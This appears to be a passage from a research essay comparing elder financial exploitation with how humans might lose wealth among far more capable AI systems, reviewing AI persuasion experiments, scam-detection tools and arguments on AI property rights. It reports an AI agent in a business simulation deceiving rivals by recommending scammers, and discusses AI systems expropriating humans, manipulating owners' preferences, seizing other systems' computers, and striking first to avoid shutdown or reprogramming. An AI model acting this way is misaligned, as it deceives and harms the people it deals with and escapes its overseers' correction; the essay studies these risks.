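| Heiding and Lermen | No money | Difference in ability not measured | Older volunteers only |
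| Gressel and colleagues | No money | AI obtained about two and a half times as much compliance as human operators | 22 people, mostly from a university |
| Anthropic, mixed markets | Nothing in the end, though participants did not know this | Leading and smallest models from one company | 69 employees |
| Zhu and colleagues | No real money | AI models up to about two years apart | No human participants |
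| Godazgar and colleagues | Part of a bonus averaging under £1 | None, because every player was human | American adults recruited online |

No experiment in the table combines older owners, substantial sums and an AI far more capable than the owners. There is fairly good evidence that AI can influence spending, but estimates of how much an older owner would lose this way have to be extrapolated from much smaller stakes. Weiguang Deng (2026), in *AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, has registered a more realistic trial, which varies how much AI helps real buyers and sellers bargain on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace.

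### Tools that protect older people

Older people can also use AI for advice, for example by asking a chatbot whether an investment is safe. *GRANDGUARD* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten AI models on 500 prompts that posed particular risks to older people, involving money, health, privacy and other subjects. A safe answer had to recognise the risk and avoid encouraging it. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered safely 89.8% of the time, but seven of the ten failed on more than half of the prompts. Most of the models tested were from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

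The models failed on many prompts that they could identify as risky. When Fan and colleagues asked them directly whether each prompt was risky, most models flagged at least 60% of the prompts. A tool that analysed the risk first and passed its reasoning to the chatbot raised one model's rate of safe answers from 39.6% to 91.8%. This suggests that developers could fix many of these failures with fairly little effort.

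The team also retrained a safety filter that classifies prompts as risky or safe, raising its accuracy from 63.3% to 96.2%. Half of the prompts in the collection were risky, which would not be true in ordinary use. If only 1% were risky and the filter misclassified risky and safe prompts at the same rate, about four in five of its warnings would be false alarms. Older users might soon learn to ignore the warnings.

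Filters do especially badly with scams that depend on friendship. Gressel and colleagues tested three commercial filters on invented conversations. One flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which used threats and urgent demands. None correctly identified any of the romance scams, because the messages seemed friendly and the request for money came later. The filters failed on the kind of conversation in which the AI had gained more trust than a human.

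A detector that follows the whole conversation might do better. Ghafariasl, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Risk Assessment of Progressive Elder Financial Scams*, trained AI models small enough for a phone, so private messages would not have to leave the device. After each exchange, the models estimated the risk of a scam from 0 to 10. The best model was wrong by 1.56 points on average, enough to rate a "severe" risk as merely "suspicious". The researchers tested the models on 40 invented conversations about investments, charities and technical support, but not on romance scams or with real users.

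Training older people has been tested more directly, but the benefits may not last. In Deng and colleagues' simulations, an AI played the scammer for some participants and a potential victim for others. At first, people who had advised the victim spotted signs of fraud better than people who had only watched a simulated scam. Repeating the practice might help, and an AI could provide it cheaply. The study measured whether people recognised fraud, so we do not know whether the training would have saved them money.

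Some protections do not require the owner to detect a fake. LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues (2025), in *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults*, held focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 about scammers who use AI to imitate a relative's voice. Participants suggested calling the relative back or agreeing on a secret word in advance. When a caller claimed to be one woman's grandson, she asked which of her three grandsons he was, and he hung up.

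These checks could work even against a very capable impostor, because someone who can imitate a voice perfectly still may not know the family's secret word. But the owner has to remember the word and be suspicious enough to ask for it, which is harder for someone with dementia. Some participants ignored all unknown callers and missed important messages, including medical ones. The researchers collected these ideas without testing them, and none would help an owner who knowingly accepts a bad offer from an AI seller.

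*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to address unequal bargaining by giving everyone a basic AI agent, or by certifying agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. A good basic agent could narrow the kind of price gap that Anthropic found. Certification would be harder to carry out, because a company with a stronger agent has little reason to give up its advantage unless the law requires it.

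The evidence that AI can protect people is weaker than the evidence that it can harm them. Researchers have shown that AI can change what people do with small amounts of real money, but they have tested most protective tools only on invented prompts and conversations. The large gains from retraining filters suggest that better protection is technically possible. A convincing trial would give some older people a working tool and compare their losses with those of similar people without it, as Carlin and colleagues did for state laws that let advisers delay payments.

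AI's persuasiveness could also help protect owners. When FBI agents warned victims of investment scams, many apparently stopped paying, and an AI could give such warnings to far more people. None of these experiments tested whether an AI could talk someone out of a payment while a scammer was urging them to pay.

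## Arguments about property among more capable AI systems, tested against the elder record

The experiments with current AI systems lasted minutes or weeks, but the retiree argument concerns a much longer period, in which AI systems would do nearly all the work and people would live off what they own. Its defenders and critics have argued mainly about expropriation, the open seizure of a group's property. Older people seldom lose their wealth that way, so their experience bears on other kinds of loss, which the debate has mostly left out.

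### Why AI systems might respect human property

Hanson argued in 2009 that people could live well among vastly more capable machines as long as the machines kept the peace with humans under the same law that they used among themselves. He thought this mattered much more than whether the machines shared human values. He reasoned that someone choosing a country to retire in would care more about prices and theft than about how the inhabitants answer surveys on their values.

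Hanson returned to the idea in *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about "ems", software copies of human brains that run much faster than the originals. In a passage that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson hopes that ordinary humans will become the retirees of the em world. He suggests that ems might be reluctant to take human property if ems and humans relied on closely connected legal and financial systems and kept many social ties with each other.

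Another version of the argument says AI systems would have a selfish reason to respect human property. An AI system becomes obsolete when better ones arrive, so if it helps take humans' property, its successors could follow the precedent and take its property too. In the interview with Filan, Assadi imagined three grades of AI more capable than humans, from A, the least capable, to C, the most. If the others took everything from the humans, the A systems would learn that owners lose their property once nobody needs their work, and that they would eventually lose theirs. The C systems might never become obsolete, but they would still need the A systems' labour, and frightened workers might strike or demand higher pay.

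Assadi is wary of the retiree analogy because people have norms about the old that AI systems may lack. In *The case for AI property rights*, he treats secure property as a focal point, an arrangement people follow because they expect everyone else to. His example is Alaska, where property outside federal ownership is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it, and Alaska could not stop them by force. He thinks they hold back mainly because taking it would make every other owner fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. He told Filan that Russian industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks seized the factories and most of the land. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so expropriation cannot explain the whole collapse.

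His argument requires many AI systems that depend on one another. He accepts that it would fail if a single AI quickly outgrew the rest of the economy, since that AI would need nobody else's trust. He puts the chance of human extinction or slavery at 5% to 10% if AI systems receive property rights, and perhaps twice that if they do not. These figures do not cover a future in which people stay alive and free but gradually lose what they own.

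Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to reach a similar proposal. They argue that under present law, a highly capable AI would belong to a company that could switch it off or reprogram it, so the AI and the humans would each do best by disabling the other first. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for harm, both sides would gain from billions of small trades that a conflict would end. A contract to keep the peace would not be enough, because after a successful attack there would be nobody left to sue. Assadi points out that this version assumes AI systems will want to buy human labour. It therefore suits people who still have something to sell better than it suits pure retirees.

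### How secure would title be?

Filan doubted that the usual reasons for property rights cover people who produce nothing. Property helps producers coordinate and gives them a reason to invest, but AI systems could take from idle humans without losing any human output. They could adopt a simple rule that protects only owners who still do useful work. Assadi answered that most AI systems would expect to eventually lose protection under that rule themselves.

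Filan then said that AIs would have a temptation to steal that the other American states do not, because an AI that seized a weaker system's computers could run more copies of itself on them. Assadi replied that the weaker systems could destroy their own data centres first, leaving nothing to steal. They agreed that this depends on how hard it will be to protect computers from damage, which nobody knows.

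Small risks also add up when there are many AI systems. Filan supposed that each one had a 0.5% chance of expropriating somebody, and that the first seizure would make later ones easier. With 139 such systems, the chance that at least one expropriates somebody is just over half. Assadi found this somewhat worrying, but thought the other AIs might protect the property system they all relied on.

Caplan had used the same percentage against Hanson ten years earlier. Ems think so fast that they would live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that if each generation of ems had a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, the risk per human year would be around 40%, which implies about 100 generations a year. He concluded that humans would probably be wiped out one year into the age of ems. But by his figures the cumulative risk passes 50% only in the second year, and that is the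 risk of losing property, not of dying. Hanson replied that he had offered a reasonable hope, not a guarantee, and that he could say little about what would happen after the year or two his book covers.

Both calculations assume that each chance is independent of the others. If the danger depends mainly on whether the legal system is sound, a good system might last for thousands of generations and a bad one might fail in the first. The total risk would then be much lower than the result of multiplying the chances, though nobody has a reliable estimate of the 0.5% figure either.

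Fear of setting a bad precedent could keep a whole population of AI systems from agreeing to take everything from humans, because a general seizure would change what every owner expects. It would do much less to restrain a single AI that steals, because one theft would hardly affect the rules in force when that AI later becomes obsolete. Police and courts have to deal with individual thieves, as they do now.

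### Owners who cannot judge the deal

Even with secure title, people would have to decide what to do with their wealth. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, expect that once AI can replace all human labour, nearly everything will eventually belong to whoever was richest at the time, or to their heirs. Among the rich, those who saved the most and invested for the highest long-term returns would pull ahead. When they model saving, Trammell and Patel assume that the best AI advisers make all investment decisions, so nobody loses money by choosing badly or trusting a disloyal adviser.

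Mowshowitz (2026), in *Dos Capital*, identifies unstated assumptions in their account, including that humans will still control their decisions and invest more or less rationally when AI systems can outthink them. He also doubts that AI systems would respect human property claims indefinitely. If they could own property, he expects them to end up with all the capital even if they never broke the law, because they would be better investors. He adds that they might seize human wealth if humans were not losing it fast enough. Losses through ordinary dealings could therefore make AI systems less tempted to seize property, but the owners would still lose their wealth.

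The elder evidence gives some support to Mowshowitz's point about rational investment. In Mazzonna and Peracchi's study, people who had not noticed their own severe memory loss did worse financially than similar people, especially if they traded shares. But these people had declined, whereas a healthy adult among AI systems would have the same mind as before and face harder decisions.

In *post agi economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit (2026) compares humans among more capable AI systems to a five-year-old living with adults. Parents can change what a child wants, often without force or deceit, by pointing out consequences or offering new experiences. A child also knows far less about the world and would be easy to exploit, so the law restricts what adults may do. Kulveit thinks people may need similar protection from AI systems that could shape their preferences.

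An owner whose preferences have changed may be pleased with a transfer they would have refused a year earlier. Mr Pritler raised the idea of his gift himself, and the Idaho widow insisted that her daughter had not told her what to do. If an AI had spent years influencing an owner's wishes, the owner would sincerely tell an independent lawyer that they wanted the deal.

Passive owners can fall behind without anyone deceiving them. Europe's landowning families entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor players, in many countries without any confiscation. Factories and railways earned more than farmland, and new firms could grow from small loans without much of the old families' money. Landowners who did invest in industry often knew too little about it to control the managers. Many families may still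 have grown richer in absolute terms. If owners fall behind the rest of the economy by 1% in each round of growth, their share halves after 69 rounds.

### Seizure and consent

A general seizure frightens other owners because it shows that their title is weaker than they thought. Mrs Gurney's sale gave her neighbours no such reason to worry. They still owned their houses as securely as before, and any buyer could rely on the land register. The same respect for property that had protected her as the owner then protected Doherty, the buyer, until her daughter persuaded a court to set the sale aside.

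The fear of being next can therefore support a firm norm against expropriation even while individual owners keep losing property through sales, gifts and powers of attorney. Older Americans live under such a norm. The government does not confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, and by the highest estimate older owners as a group lose only 0.14% of their wealth to exploitation each year. But some lose almost everything, usually through a transaction they or their agents approved.

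Assadi's historical evidence includes a case between seizure and consent. He argues that the American government acted irrationally when President Andrew Jackson broke its treaties and removed the Cherokee from their land, because other tribes then had no reason to trust its promises. He contrasts this with Thomas Jefferson's earlier plan, under which tribes that adopted modern farming might need only a tenth of their land, and the government could acquire most of the rest in exchange for ploughs and training. Assadi described this to Filan as a "semi-coerced sale" and called it economically rational, though he did not say it was just. Each tribe would have kept recognised title to its remaining land, so an AI that followed this example could respect property rights and still acquire most of the land.

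Assadi also gives the example of a man who sells ice cream on a beach and could never understand how Amazon runs its business. Amazon does not take his property, so Assadi concludes that ownership can be secure despite a large gap in sophistication. But the ice cream seller seldom has to negotiate with Amazon over anything important. His property might be less secure if he had to sell Amazon his house, take its advice on his pension and let it draft both contracts. People living off investments among AI systems would need to make decisions like these for the rest of their lives.

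Salib and Goldstein's argument also depends on the claim that trades benefit both sides, because each party gives up something it values less than what it receives. This usually holds when both parties know what they are exchanging. Mr Pritler did not know that his gift would create a tax bill, and an owner who misjudges a contract can likewise lose wealth in a trade that looked voluntary. Billions of contracts between humans and AI systems would create enormous gains, but each contract could also cause this kind of loss.

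Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, models an AI that cares nothing for human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. The AI can buy the zinc or steal it. It does best if it steals and goes unpunished (a payoff of S), less well if it trades (E), and worst if it steals and humans punish it (−P). If humans lose less from punishing the AI than from the theft, they will punish it, and the AI will trade because it foresees this.

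In that model, humans always know when the AI has stolen something. If they instead detect and punish a theft with probability d, the AI does better by stealing whenever (1 − d)S − dP is greater than E. Suppose, for illustration, that a successful theft gains the AI 10 (S), trading gains it 6 (E), and punishment takes away 10 (P). The AI then trades only if humans catch more than one theft in five. In the New York study, about one case of elder exploitation in 44 reached an agency. If humans punished AI thefts at that rate, P would have to exceed 166, nearly 17 times the gain from a successful theft, for trading to be the better choice.

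Thompson then removes the threat of punishment and finds that an AI may still show restraint in three situations. It may do so if people can move to a rival AI. If they are trapped, it may leave them enough to keep producing, as a far-sighted autocrat would. If it has no long-term interest in them, it may have to pay in advance for goods they would otherwise refuse to make. Retirees who produce nothing can only threaten to leave, and they will not leave unless they notice a bad deal. In Anthropic's market experiment, users rated the weaker agent's deals as no less fair than the stronger agent's.

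### Would AI systems need rules against fraud?

AI systems would have their own reasons to outlaw fraud, because they would differ in ability and information. An older system buying from a newer one could be cheated just as a human could. A commenter on Kulveit's post cites Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which AI agents run competing businesses. When rivals asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recommend good suppliers, it gave them contact details for scammers. To trade in such a market, systems would need some way to punish dishonesty, and under Hanson's condition that one law applies to everyone, humans would have the same protection.

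This is a good reply as far as outright lying is concerned, and AI investigators might enforce the rules better than human police do. But rules that suit AI traders may be too demanding for people. A disclosure rule might let a seller send every buyer a 4,000-page contract a second before the deadline, because any AI buyer could read it in time. To be protected, human buyers would need either a rule that allowed for their limits or an agent able to read the contract.

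Rules against fraud also don't cover most bad bargains. Lawmakers could cover some of them by extending the presumption of undue influence to any large transaction between a person and a much more capable AI, and by accepting advice from an independent AI as evidence that the deal was fair. AI sellers might respond by charging people more or refusing to deal with them. Weaker AI systems might want a similar rule for themselves, but they might not set its threshold low enough to help humans.

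Human law already provides a rough test of whether people protect weaker owners because they expect to become weak themselves. Most younger adults expect to grow old, and they can vote for laws that would protect them when they do. They have kept pensions and title largely safe from confiscation, yet an American who is tricked into approving a bank transfer still has no general right to a refund. One reason may be that few people expect to develop dementia or fall for a scam. Another is that protection against exploitation limits what owners may do with their own money, whereas a ban on confiscation does not. Assadi expects AI systems to know from the start that newer ones will follow, so they may foresee their own obsolescence more clearly than people foresee their own decline. Among humans, though, fear of later weakness has produced stronger rules against seizure than against exploitation.

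### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

An older owner's situation today differs in several ways from that of a healthy person living among far more capable AI systems, and some of these differences favour the healthy person.

| Feature | Older owners today | People among far more capable AI systems | Effect on losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Relatives, carers and friendly strangers gain it over months or years | An AI could gain it from millions of people at once | Raises them if the AI serves someone else's interests |
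| Dependence | Some owners cannot afford to offend the person who feeds or drives them | People without earnings may rely on AI for most goods and services | Raises them if one system supplies everything, much less if switching is easy |
| Isolation | Some owners have nobody to ask for a second opinion | Healthy people can keep their friends, but those friends may be equally outmatched | Lowers them for crude scams, with little effect on deals that no human can judge |
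| Unawareness | Many owners do not notice their own decline | People would know that AI is more capable, but might not recognise a particular bad deal | Lowers them if people seek help, otherwise little effect |
| Third-party protectors | Bank staff, investigators and judges are about as capable as the abuser | Human protectors would be outmatched too, while AI protectors might not be | Raises them unless capable AI does the protecting |
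| Ability of the taker | Abusers are rarely much cleverer than average | The counterparty could be better than any human at every part of the deal | Raises them |
| Kinship and shared interests | Family members have access and may expect to inherit, but many also care for the owner | An AI has no family tie, though developers may train it to care about people | Uncertain |
| Agents acting for the owner | Owners rely on human agents, some of whom steal | An AI agent could be as capable as the other side's | Lowers them if the agent is loyal |

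The table leaves out the effects of the illness itself. As dementia approaches, households may lose some of their wealth because of symptoms that healthy people don't have, so applying those figures to healthy humans among AI systems would probably exaggerate the danger.

The taker's ability is a consideration on the other side, and perhaps a much stronger one. Neither Doherty nor Mrs MacDougall's son-in-law needed unusual intelligence, because they relied mostly on trust and access. This suggests that a modest advantage is enough when the owner is already vulnerable. No elder case involves a taker with a very large advantage, so the record cannot show how much such a taker would get from an owner who is alert, healthy and suspicious.

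It is unclear how kinship affects the comparison with AI. A son can take his mother's money more easily than a stranger can, and he may tell himself it will be his one day. But affection also explains why most families look after ageing parents without robbing them, and many relatives catch thefts by others. An AI would have no inheritance to wait for, and if its developer had trained it well, it might protect an owner more reliably than a tired carer with debts. Assadi believes the first highly capable systems will be fairly easy to align with human wishes, but he expects the values of later generations of AI to drift.

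That possibility matters most for AI agents acting for the owner. A loyal agent as capable as the seller's would remove much of the disadvantage, and the owner would not need to understand every contract. But the owner would have to judge the loyalty of a system far more capable than any human adviser. George Ferrara faced an easier version of this problem when he chose his nephew. Owners could hire a second AI from another company to check the first, which would help as long as the two did not share a weakness or collude. Owners would not need to match an agent's ability if somebody else could inspect its work, as regulators do with financial advisers.

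### Fifty years of small losses

How much owners lose each year matters more than whether they lose anything. If an owner loses a fixed fraction *l* of their wealth each year, the share left after 50 years, before any investment returns, is (1 − *l*)^50. The owner keeps 95% at an annual loss of 0.1%, 61% at 1%, and 0.5% at 10%.

The elder evidence offers a rough comparison for each rate. The lowest is slightly below the highest estimate for older Americans as a group. The middle rate is close to the 0.8% of their financial assets that households lost each year, relative to similar households, as dementia approached. After dementia began, median wealth in Choi and colleagues' study fell by about 11% a year, but care costs explain roughly half of that, so even this group did not lose 10% a year to exploitation or bad decisions.

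Investment returns change the result. The next table assumes the owner reinvests everything and loses the same fraction each year. In its last column, the owner earns 5% a year while total wealth in the economy grows by 7%.

| Annual loss rate | Kept before returns | Final wealth with 5% returns | Final wealth with 20% returns | Share of total wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
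| None | 100% | 11.5 times the start | 9,100 times | 39% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 10.9 times | 8,700 times | 37% |
| 1% | 61% | 6.9 times | 5,500 times | 24% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.06 times | 47 times | 0.2% |

With annual returns of 20%, someone who started with $100,000 and lost a tenth of their wealth every year would still have $4.7 million after 50 years. If prices did not rise, that person could live very comfortably, much as Hanson imagined. But if everyone else's wealth had also grown by 20% a year, the person's share of the economy would have shrunk to 0.5% of its original size. Absolute wealth better measures whether people can afford food and a doctor, while relative share matters more for political influence and for anything in fixed supply, such as land by the sea.

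In the first row, nobody exploits the owner, but their share still falls to 39% because their investments grow two percentage points more slowly than the economy. They lose more this way than they would to exploitation at 1% a year if their returns kept pace. Trammell and Patel give reasons to expect such a gap. Large investors can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers, and the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly ordinary homes that would gain little from automation. An owner who avoided bad deals by leaving everything in a house could therefore end up with a smaller share than one who invested boldly and was sometimes cheated.

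Spending also reduces an owner's share of total wealth. Someone whose returns match economic growth but who spends 4% of their wealth each year keeps only 13% of their original share after 50 years, even if nobody cheats them. Retirees normally spend part of what they own, so a shrinking share is not by itself a sign of abuse.

The same average loss rate can also leave owners in very different positions. If everyone loses 1% a year, after 50 years everyone has 61% of what they would otherwise have had. If one owner in a hundred loses everything each year and the others lose nothing, the expected total is the same, but 39% of the owners are ruined after 50 years. Losses to elder fraud are closer to the second pattern.

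Caplan's point about speed also applies here. An AI agent might buy and sell on its owner's behalf thousands of times a year. A loss of 0.01% of the owner's wealth in each round would be too small to notice, but a hundred such rounds a year would add up to about 1%.

### Predictions that could fail

If owners lose money because the other side is more capable, better AI should narrow the gap in losses between older people with dementia and those without it, because both groups would be far less capable than the AI. If a very capable AI caller repeated the Rush fake-agency experiment, it should deceive the people without dementia who spoke to it almost as often as those with dementia. If it fooled people without dementia no more often than the original caller did, this would suggest that impairment itself matters more than the difference in ability, and that healthy people have less to fear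 from AI than the elder record implies.

Researchers could also test the obsolescence motive in a simulated economy. They could tell some AI agents that newer models would replace them, tell the others nothing about replacement, and let all of them vote on rules. If the motive works as Assadi describes, the agents that expect replacement should vote more often to protect the property of owners who no longer work. The elder record suggests they would be less willing to pay for protection against bad bargains. Equally strong support for both protections would count against the second prediction.

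Another prediction is that when people trade houses, annuities or loans with AI systems, and courts enforce title, most of their losses should come from valid transactions, and complaints should rise more slowly than losses. Auditors could check this by comparing the prices people get on their own with those capable AI agents get for similar assets. If the prices were the same, or if complaints rose as fast as losses, the worry about consent would look exaggerated.

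A capable agent should close most of any such price gap for owners if the agent's maker earns nothing from the other side. An agent supplied by the seller should help much less. If independent agents did no better than the seller's, owners would need another protection, such as a right to cancel large transactions. If both kinds worked well, competition between AI companies might be protecting customers without special rules.

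The annual loss rate offers a test of the optimistic case. Suppose AI agents become common in shopping, banking and property sales, and ten years later older Americans still lose less than 0.2% of their wealth a year, counting losses from bad bargains. That would be good evidence that ordinary owners can keep their property among more capable counterparties, at least if the gap in ability grows no wider after that. If the rate rose above 1%, it would mean secure title was failing to protect them even without expropriation.
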